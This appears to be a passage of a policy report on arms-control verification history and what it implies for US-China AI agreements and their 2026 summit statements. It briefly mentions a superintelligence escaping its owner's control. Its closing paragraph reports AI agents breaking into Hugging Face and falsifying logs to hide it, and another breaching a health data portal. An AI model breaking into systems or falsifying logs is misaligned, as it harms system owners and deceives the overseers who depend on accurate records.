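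The leader and the follower also want different things from an agreement. A freeze would keep the follower in second place. Vaynman and Volpe observed in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it had caught up with the United States. A cap on training might let the follower catch up, because the leader would have to stop at the threshold while the follower could continue until it reached the same point. The leader would also have more valuable methods for inspectors to steal, and the follower might not want anyone to measure how far behind it was.

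These differences don't rule out a deal in Coe and Vaynman's model, because one side can compensate the other with concessions elsewhere as long as the agreement saves enough to leave both better off. Their basic model lets only one state arm, but they report that the main results hold when both can. Compensation may be difficult in practice. For example, the United States could offer to relax its export controls on chips, but that would give China what it needs to catch up.

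The follower can also do some harm. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might accept equal damage to both AI programmes, because the leader would lose more. The threat of sabotage could give the leader a reason to negotiate, but inspections would increase that threat if they showed a rival what to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) leaves open whether deliberately keeping states' AI capabilities in balance could be a less burdensome way to reduce the risk of preventive war.

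### Would a race defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the belief in a decisive advantage to argue against racing. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that the belief is correct and that governments are well informed and care most about survival. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent then has reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories while it still can. Enough secrecy to prevent theft would make an attack more likely, because the rival could no longer keep pace by stealing the results.

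Winning the AI race would also be dangerous. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten its own owner if it escaped control. It would probably have to improve very quickly to outpace every competitor, which would leave little time to make it safe. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions, including the democracy that an American project was supposed to protect.

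Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their invented example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

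Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when p is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, even weak verification would be enough, as Katzke and Futerman argue.

The answer depends heavily on how bad it is to be overtaken. If the advantage is decisive, a state that holds back while its rival races may not survive, so suppose that this outcome is worth −50 instead of 0. Restraint then makes sense only if the rival is at least 86 per cent likely to hold back. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race is almost as deadly. If a mutual race is worth −45, the required probability falls to about 38 per cent. Their case for imperfect verification therefore works only if governments fear a mutual race nearly as much as being overtaken.

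Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government would race. The United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds the system, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers either outcome fatal and cares only about its own survival, it will build the system because that is the smaller risk. If leaders are confident that they can win and keep control, they may value victory above mutual restraint, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman show what governments should want if they accept certain premises, but this isn't evidence of what governments do want. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even states tempted to cheat can reach a deal, but it needs better monitoring.

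Katzke and Futerman are also more optimistic about that monitoring. They agree that AI in general is too hard to distinguish and too widely used for arms control. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out because its data centres would be so large, and they think nothing in the economy would yet depend on it. They suggest keeping its training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI. Size would help an observer find the project, but a company's next commercial model might need an equally large site, and the same training run could serve both purposes. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computation.

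### Is domestic politics the bigger obstacle?

Katzke and Futerman consider a lack of political will a bigger barrier than technology. Many earlier scholars of arms control similarly thought domestic politics did more to prevent agreements than fear of spying, though they knew that this fear complicated negotiations. A government has to win over legislators, generals and voters, and opponents can reject any monitoring plan as either too weak to catch cheating or so intrusive that it enables spying.

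Coe and Vaynman reply that the trade-off makes the domestic argument so hard to win. Hawks in one country demand inspections strict enough to deter cheating, and the other country refuses them because they would expose too much. If strict inspections were harmless, the other country could accept them and the hawks would get what they asked for. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that people who want their country to be superior should still prefer to achieve superiority as cheaply as possible, so wanting it isn't enough to rule out a deal.

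The reply works better against opponents who sincerely worry about cheating than against people who benefit from the race or would oppose any limit, however well inspectors could check it. Coe and Vaynman's model treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out companies that would lose revenue under a cap and armed services that would lose a programme. Such interests do appear in their own account of the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, in which the Soviet leadership decided that its military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

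Domestic obstacles to AI verification may go beyond hawks and generals, because private companies own many of the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may block an agreement before the technical limits of monitoring do. A monitoring method that revealed almost nothing except compliance would help to show whether the main obstacle is domestic interests or, as Coe and Vaynman argue, how much else inspection reveals. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the method should win over many of the people who now object to inspection, but if domestic interests are the main obstacle, many of them would find other reasons to object.

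## When have major powers refused inspectors, and when have they let them in?

A government that fears what inspectors would see has good reason to give another excuse, because admitting the fear would show its rival where to look. Historians can sometimes compare the public reason with cabinet papers, secret recordings or memoirs. In several well-known refusals, these sources show that the government did fear exposure.

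### Britain between the wars

In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers capped the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships through the Washington and London naval treaties, but their talks about armies and air forces produced no limits.

The naval treaties had no inspectors, because governments thought they could detect large violations without them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open where spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Coe and Vaynman report that the Admiralty knew small breaches of the tonnage limits might escape notice, but thought a large one would soon become obvious.

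Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. France therefore insisted on inspections for any deal on land or air forces. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France considered that supervision effective, but Britain still refused to open its own forces to inspection.

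Britain's private papers show that it objected because inspections could expose its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that inspectors might discover how small some stocks of war material had become. The next year, the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried about what France would see, because Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack. Inspections would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. The United States similarly feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

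These officials were advising their own government in secret, so their advice is good evidence of the motive. It doesn't prove that Britain would have accepted limits on its army and air force if inspections had been harmless.

### The test-ban talks of 1963

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. According to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official American account, the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors because seismometers couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were good enough.

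The Soviet position on inspections changed repeatedly. In August 1960 Moscow offered three inspections a year against an American proposal of 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would accept two or three after all. He believed that Kennedy's negotiator, Arthur Dean, had agreed to two to four.

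Kennedy answered in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten inspections. Dean had held the conversations without an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that a Soviet official later told the American editor Norman Cousins that his leaders felt they had been "hoodwinked". By February 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections, but the Soviet Union would still accept no more than three.

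Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate. Daley points out that no seismologist had worked out either one. Suppose, with invented figures, that instruments record 50 unexplained tremors in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would give them a 28 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site, and seven would give them a 55 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they could also visit a test site and miss the evidence.

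In public, Khrushchev said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, by his son Sergei, gives a more specific reason for his opposition. In 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed that each side let the other fly over its territory. According to Sergei, Khrushchev refused because the flights would reveal how much weaker the Soviet Union was, which might tempt the United States to attack first. By Sergei's figures, the United States had a nuclear advantage of more than ten to one in 1956. Sergei says his father opposed later inspections for the same reason. A son's recollection decades later is weaker evidence than a cabinet paper, but it suggests that Khrushchev, like the British ministers, was hiding weakness.

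To address the fear of spying, Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution during the inspectors' journey, as long as they could confirm that they had reached the right place. He admitted that a tremor might occur near a sensitive military site, but thought the two sides could find an arrangement. They did not, and on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Three weeks later the governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

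Even with four more inspections, the two sides might not have agreed to a complete ban. The National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure on both sides to continue testing, and American agencies were preparing a new series of underground tests in the month their government signed the treaty.

### SALT I and what satellites could count

Washington and Moscow also discussed freezing their long-range nuclear forces in 1964 but didn't reach an agreement until 1972, when they accepted similar limits in the SALT I agreements. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which had improved enough by then for each side to check the other without entering its territory.

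The SALT I negotiators set limits on launchers, meaning missile silos and the launch tubes on submarines, because satellites could see them. They didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellite photographs couldn't show, and both countries went on to fit several warheads to many of their missiles. The agreement spared both governments the risk of inspections but allowed the number of warheads to keep growing.

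### Why inspectors could live at a Soviet missile factory

The missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty were smaller than those in silos, and crews moved them on trucks, often at night. Satellites couldn't keep track of them, so verifying an agreement required inspectors.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the inspectors would study weapons that the treaty didn't cover. American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

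Coe and Vaynman blame this for the first round's failure, but the two sides also disagreed about the missiles themselves. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. Disagreement over inspections would have made a deal difficult in any case, and it was still delaying the treaty in 1987, after the negotiators had settled most other terms.

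In the second round, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant instead of access to almost any site. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership, now under Mikhail Gorbachev, also set aside its armed forces' objections, which it attributed mainly to embarrassment. Both governments knew the new plan could miss some violations. In a National Academies Press volume, an American official stressed that the finished treaty did not let either side inspect wherever and whenever it wanted.

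The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans chose the factory at Votkinsk, a town near the Ural Mountains that the Soviet Union had closed to foreigners. The factory had assembled the SS-20, a missile banned by the treaty. Soviet inspectors went to the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the Pershing II missile.

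The inspectors could patrol the perimeter, run monitoring equipment, watch the exits and inspect certain railcars. At Magna, the Soviet team examined every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile (Lifflander 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). They didn't need to study how the factory worked, because a missile is several metres long and had to leave through a gate. Each side also paid close attention to how the other treated its inspectors. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* (Federation of American Scientists) reports that reciprocal treatment was a significant issue in meetings with the Soviet hosts in the first weeks.

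The arrangement lasted until 31 May 2001. Totals published by International Information Programs, an American government information service, add up to 1,846 missiles eliminated by the Soviet side. An American official counted 540 inspections by the United States over the 13 years, while Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* gives 770 American and 440 Russian ones. The two tallies are probably based on different definitions of an inspection, but both show that inspections became routine, which had seemed impossible in 1983. Two former directors of the American inspection agency made the same point from their own experience in Defense One (2020).

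Russia didn't value the access as much as the United States did. A later treaty, START, allowed each side to keep monitoring a missile plant in the other's country. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk, but Russia didn't use its right to monitor a US plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The American team left when START expired in 2009. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile and withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, long after the treaty's inspections had ended.

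### Iraq and inspectors who helped its enemies

Iraq was not a major power, and the United Nations forced it to accept inspectors in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. Their job was to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq hid parts of its programmes for years. It had suspended them by 1996, but it kept blocking inspectors, and the United States took this as evidence that it still had something to hide.

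Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein mainly feared for his own safety. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and organised his protection. Almost every obstructed visit involved one of these places or people connected with them.

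Recordings that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion support this account. On them, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether a new request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Koblentz found no evidence for the common alternative explanation, that Iraq wanted to keep Iran guessing about its weapons. Concealment was clearly another motive in the early 1990s, and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Outsiders at the time therefore could not easily tell whether Iraq was refusing an inspection to hide weapons work or to protect the regime.

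These inspectors worked for the United Nations, so using an international body doesn't by itself keep a rival's spies out.

### Two conventions and two industries

Chemical and biological weapons are both made using processes that civilian companies also use. In the 1990s, governments tried to set up inspections for both, but succeeded only for chemical weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons completely and opens parts of the civilian chemical industry to inspection. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that about 100 inspectors enforce it from The Hague. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and the treaty organisation's executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote.

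No member has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that members don't request one when a great power backs the suspected state. A government that demands an inspection may also have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how the procedure would work against a country that resisted.

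The United States accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention on terms that weaken it. When the Senate approved ratification in April 1997, it required that no sample taken in the United States leave the country for analysis. It also required a criminal search warrant for a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any site whose owner refused consent. The following year, Congress passed an implementing law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

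American chemical manufacturers supported the convention. Their trade association had advised the negotiators, and its members would have faced trade restrictions if the United States had not joined. Drug companies opposed a similar plan for biological weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the others that the United States couldn't support the draft and that no amendment would fix it. He argued that the inspections wouldn't catch cheating and would endanger national security and confidential business information. He also objected to the draft's possible effect on export controls.

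The business argument reflected years of lobbying by American drug companies against routine visits. A company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that makes a drug, and a visitor who obtained a few cells could grow more. The companies also pointed out that a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant, so a visit might expose their methods and still prove very little.

In September 2001 The New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects, including a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory that the Pentagon had built from commercial equipment. Administration officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Mahley had said much the same in general terms, so the stated and real reasons overlapped. The new Bush administration also disliked several other multilateral agreements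 that year, and Daley attributes the protocol's failure partly to ordinary disputes of this kind.

### What a count of treaties can show

Individual cases may mislead because scholars tend to pick those that suit their argument. Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keep a database of arms control agreements. Two teams analysed it during a two-day event in April 2026.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in 47.4 per cent of cases. Two states can inspect each other fairly easily, but a hundred states would need thousands of separate arrangements to do so. All ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other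 national technical means appear in bilateral treaties. Mutual inspection is therefore the closest precedent for a restraint agreement between Washington and Beijing.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues looked at 128 agreements going back to 1817 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. They think verification requires mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel highly vulnerable. The INF talks only partly fit this description, since the two governments negotiated over inspections for so long because they didn't trust each other.

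The database contains only agreements that states concluded, so it leaves out the comprehensive test ban that failed in 1963 and the biological weapons protocol that failed in 2001. It can't show how often a demand for inspections ended the talks. If negotiators dropped inspections to get a treaty signed, the database records the treaty but not the inspections they gave up.

It also records what the treaty texts allow, which may differ from what happened. A challenge inspection that no one has ever requested can count as a mechanism, just as 13 years of daily checks at Votkinsk can. The 99 mechanisms aren't independent, because each treaty contains three on average and negotiators often copied earlier texts. The percentages describe how states have designed inspections once they agreed to have them, and don't measure how likely two rivals are to agree.

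### New START and Iran

In the two most recent disputes, access ended after a state had granted it. New START, signed in 2010, allowed Russia and the United States to each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

The United States wanted to resume inspections in August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, but Russia refused. According to an opinion article by Ritter (2022), a former American weapons inspector, Russia complained that the United States was demanding access for its own inspectors while denying it to Russian ones. Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and made visas harder to get. The American government replied that Russian inspectors could still travel.

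In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START altogether and gave another reason. Ukrainian drones had struck bases that housed Russian nuclear bombers, and he accused the West of helping to prepare the attacks. He called it absurd that the same countries now wanted to inspect those bases. Russia may also have hoped to use the treaty to put pressure on Washington over the war, but historians don't yet have the private papers to settle the question. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Wan and colleagues see no successor in sight.

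Under its 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran likewise let the IAEA closely monitor its reactors and centrifuge plants but gave inspectors no easy access to military bases, where it had reportedly tested explosives useful for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Iran's fear that inspections of the bases would help the United States choose targets. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran gradually reduced the inspectors' access, and in 2022 it removed some of their cameras.

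In June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them later that month. Iran suspended cooperation and accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the deal after United Nations sanctions returned. By late 2025 the agency could no longer verify where Iran kept about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. American and Israeli forces struck Iran again in February 2026.

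No public evidence shows that the attackers relied on the agency's data, and the main sites were already well known. Iran had another reason to keep inspectors away, since it had never fully explained the uranium traces they had found at undeclared sites. Its refusal, like Iraq's, could mean guilt, fear or both. But any government considering opening its sites can see that inspections didn't protect Iran from attack.

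### How far the conditions carry over to AI

The table compares the cases by how much a rival could learn from outside and what the host stood to lose by opening up.

| Case | Could a rival see enough from outside? | What the host feared revealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | yes | little, since nobody had to enter | limits without inspectors |
| British land and air forces, 1932–33 | no | empty stores | refusal |
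| Underground nuclear tests, 1963 | partly | Soviet weakness | refusal |
| SALT I, 1972 | yes | little, since nobody had to enter | limits without inspectors |
| INF missiles, 1987 | no | designs of permitted weapons | inspectors at agreed sites |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | no | the ruler's own security | imposed inspections, then obstruction |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | no | trade and military secrets | inspectors, with an American right to refuse |
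| Biological weapons, 2001 | no | strains, processes and biodefence work | refusal |
| New START, 2022–23 | partly | nuclear bases during a war | inspections ended |

States accepted limits most easily when the object was large, slow to build and easy to recognise. The biggest AI data centres share these features. An agreement could cap the number or power supply of such sites, much as SALT I capped launchers, and satellites could check much of this cap. They couldn't check a cap on training runs, because compliance depends on what the chips are doing. A cap on sites could also fail as SALT I did. Developers would get more out of each permitted site by improving their algorithms, just as the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each permitted missile.

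Inspection at Votkinsk was safe for the host because the inspectors could do their work at the gate. A developer can send a finished AI model out over a cable, where inspectors at a gate wouldn't see it. They could instead count advanced chips leaving the few factories that make them, without seeing any model. But the most important of these factories are in Taiwan, so the United States and China couldn't simply open their own factories to each other's inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do in 1987.

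The INF inspectors were also looking for weapons that both sides had agreed to destroy, so the host mainly had to protect other things. An AI developer would keep using the machines that inspectors want to check, and its most valuable secrets would be inside them. Baker, who was later lead author on the RAND paper, is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the superpowers even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. He thinks states could protect secrets at AI sites too, provided engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing data. The nuclear record supports him on disclosing locations, but it offers little guidance on inspecting machines whose contents a visitor could copy.

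The attitude of private owners influenced both the chemical and the biological talks. Leading AI companies resemble drug companies more than chemical manufacturers, because much of their value lies in something small and easy to copy. They might still support inspections if staying outside an agreement meant losing customers or chips, just as the threat of trade restrictions helped persuade the chemical industry.

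Reciprocity would be harder to arrange for AI than it was for two missile plants. American and Soviet inspectors watched similar factories under the same rules, and each side could retaliate if the other mistreated its team. The United States and China have different secrets to protect, so an equal number of visits could expose one more than the other. Even a dispute over flights and visas can give one side grounds to stop inspections, as happened under New START.

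Inspections were most likely to break down when the host believed that its inspectors' governments were helping to attack it. Iraq had good evidence for this belief, and Russia and Iran at least claimed to hold it. The United States and China aren't at war, so an AI agreement between them would face less of this problem today than New START did in 2023. A crisis over Taiwan could quickly change that, and each government would want to know what was happening in the other's data centres just as it closed its own to inspectors.

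Past inspection systems also took a long time to become strong. Baker finds no known major failure in the best nuclear verification systems, but all of these grew out of weaker ones, some of which missed serious violations. The superpowers opened their intermediate-range missiles to inspection before the long-range missiles that mattered more to them. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying a complete nuclear test ban. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so an inspection system that developed at the nuclear pace would be checking for outdated kinds of training runs.

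## What have Washington and Beijing said about limits and monitoring?

In the published accounts of their 2026 summits, the American and Chinese leaders call for safety and human control, but neither government offers to let the other inspect an AI site. Outsiders trying to explain the two governments' positions have only speeches, summit statements and what officials tell reporters, whereas historians can explain why Britain refused inspectors in the 1930s because they have read the cabinet's private papers.

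This silence is weaker evidence than a refusal. The two governments haven't agreed on any limit to AI development, so they have had nothing to check. A government may also keep quiet about the access it would accept so that it can bargain later.

### Washington: no global authority, and a lead to protect

American officials object most clearly to worldwide rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later he wrote that talks with China must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Washington has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. In November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation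 (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the Trump administration now uses as its name for AI in general.)

These statements reject an international AI agency but do not rule out a deal between two governments. Bilateral arms control treaties are also the ones in which the parties usually inspect each other.

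In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump said his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He didn't explain what data the system would use or who would run it. The United States had rejected inspections under the same convention in 2001, partly to protect commercial and biodefence secrets. Software that analyses trade records, publications and satellite images would put fewer of those secrets at risk, but it wouldn't reveal what happens inside a laboratory. Trump was also proposing to use AI to check other countries' biology, which is very different from letting other countries check American AI.

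Trump's remarks on limiting AI itself changed during the autumn of 2026. Just before he met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). After their next meeting, in Shenzhen, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence (SI) "may be too super", and told reporters at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate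 them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prepared the incident channel with Chinese officials, told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead in the AI race, but that this has nothing to do with agreeing that a human should take part in any major military operation. The two positions are compatible because a rule about who authorises an attack doesn't stop anyone from training a stronger model. Bessent's reasoning doesn't support a cap on training runs, however, because a cap would restrict the race itself.

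### Beijing: shared rules and national control

Chinese leaders have been much more willing than American leaders to call for international rules. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi asked developers to keep AI under human control and to build systems that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

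The 2023 phrase about monitoring comes closest to verification, but it describes what developers should build and gives no foreign government a right to review anything. The same document calls for respect for national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, which plainly refers to American export controls. Beijing therefore wants international rules partly to restrain Washington. It would probably see a cap on chips, checked against American sales records, as another export control.

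Sovereignty needn't rule out inspectors altogether, since China already admits international inspectors to some industrial sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An article published in September 2026 by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, argued that AI cooperation need not involve sharing model parameters (the weights) or core technology. The article suggests where Beijing might set the boundary, though it isn't a government offer. Under that boundary, counting chips or computing operations could be allowed, but rerunning a Chinese company's training on a verifier's machines would not be.

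The Chinese Foreign Ministry has been less specific. On 24 July 2026, after reports that the two countries' leaders would discuss AI, its spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' "important consensus", according to Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). His answer didn't commit China to any limit or any way of checking one.

Chinese commentators were suspicious of the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), a common argument in state media was that Washington had asked for them because it feared losing the AI race, and would tighten its controls on China anyway. An article from Fudan University (2026), published shortly after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Neither view shows what the Chinese government would accept, but the suspicion makes it harder for Chinese officials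 to present an American monitoring proposal as a safety measure.

### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but announced their first concrete arrangements after the September summit. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The relevant passage, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes no limit on AI and no means of checking what either side reports. At the same summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave things as they were was at best incomplete.

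Bessent described the next steps in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings but warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries. Nothing on this agenda requires either side to show that it is telling the truth, because laboratories can compare testing methods without letting anyone see the models they test.

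Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments gave different accounts of the result. According to the report by China's state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. Trump proposed cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy, according to the same report. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship rather than for AI. The Chinese report doesn't mention verification, inspection or military AI.

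A day after the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

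| Occasion | What officials said about limits | What they said about checking |
|---|---|---|
| Washington summit, September | no limit agreed; Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them | a channel to report incidents, but no way to check a report |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November | no limit; an exchange of testing methods | prompt alerts about incidents; no inspection reported |
| Shenzhen, Chinese account | AI should remain under human control | nothing |
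| Shenzhen, American accounts | humans in military decisions, "joint guardrails" to follow | no method announced |

Even if Beijing confirms the military agreement, a rival will find it very hard to check. Human involvement could mean an officer studying an AI system's recommendation for an hour or approving it in two seconds, and the attack would look the same from outside. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could start relying on the machine unless the rules define which decisions stay with people. He added that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, also without verification.

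Trump and Xi also met Russia's President Putin in Shenzhen, and agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks. Afterwards Trump said it was very hard for a leader to announce that his country had 4,000 nuclear weapons and would give up half, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. Governments have decades of experience counting nuclear weapons, so better verification alone would not produce an AI agreement. The next chance for one is a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, which officials expect at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

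### What the incident channel would need

A hotline works without inspectors because each side decides what to report. The governments have announced few of the steps needed to set one up. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody has said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert.

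Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The company has to notice and tell the US government. American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China and how much to reveal. Chinese officials have to judge whether the message describes an accident or is cover for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for passing those reports to each other.

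Such cases have already happened. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

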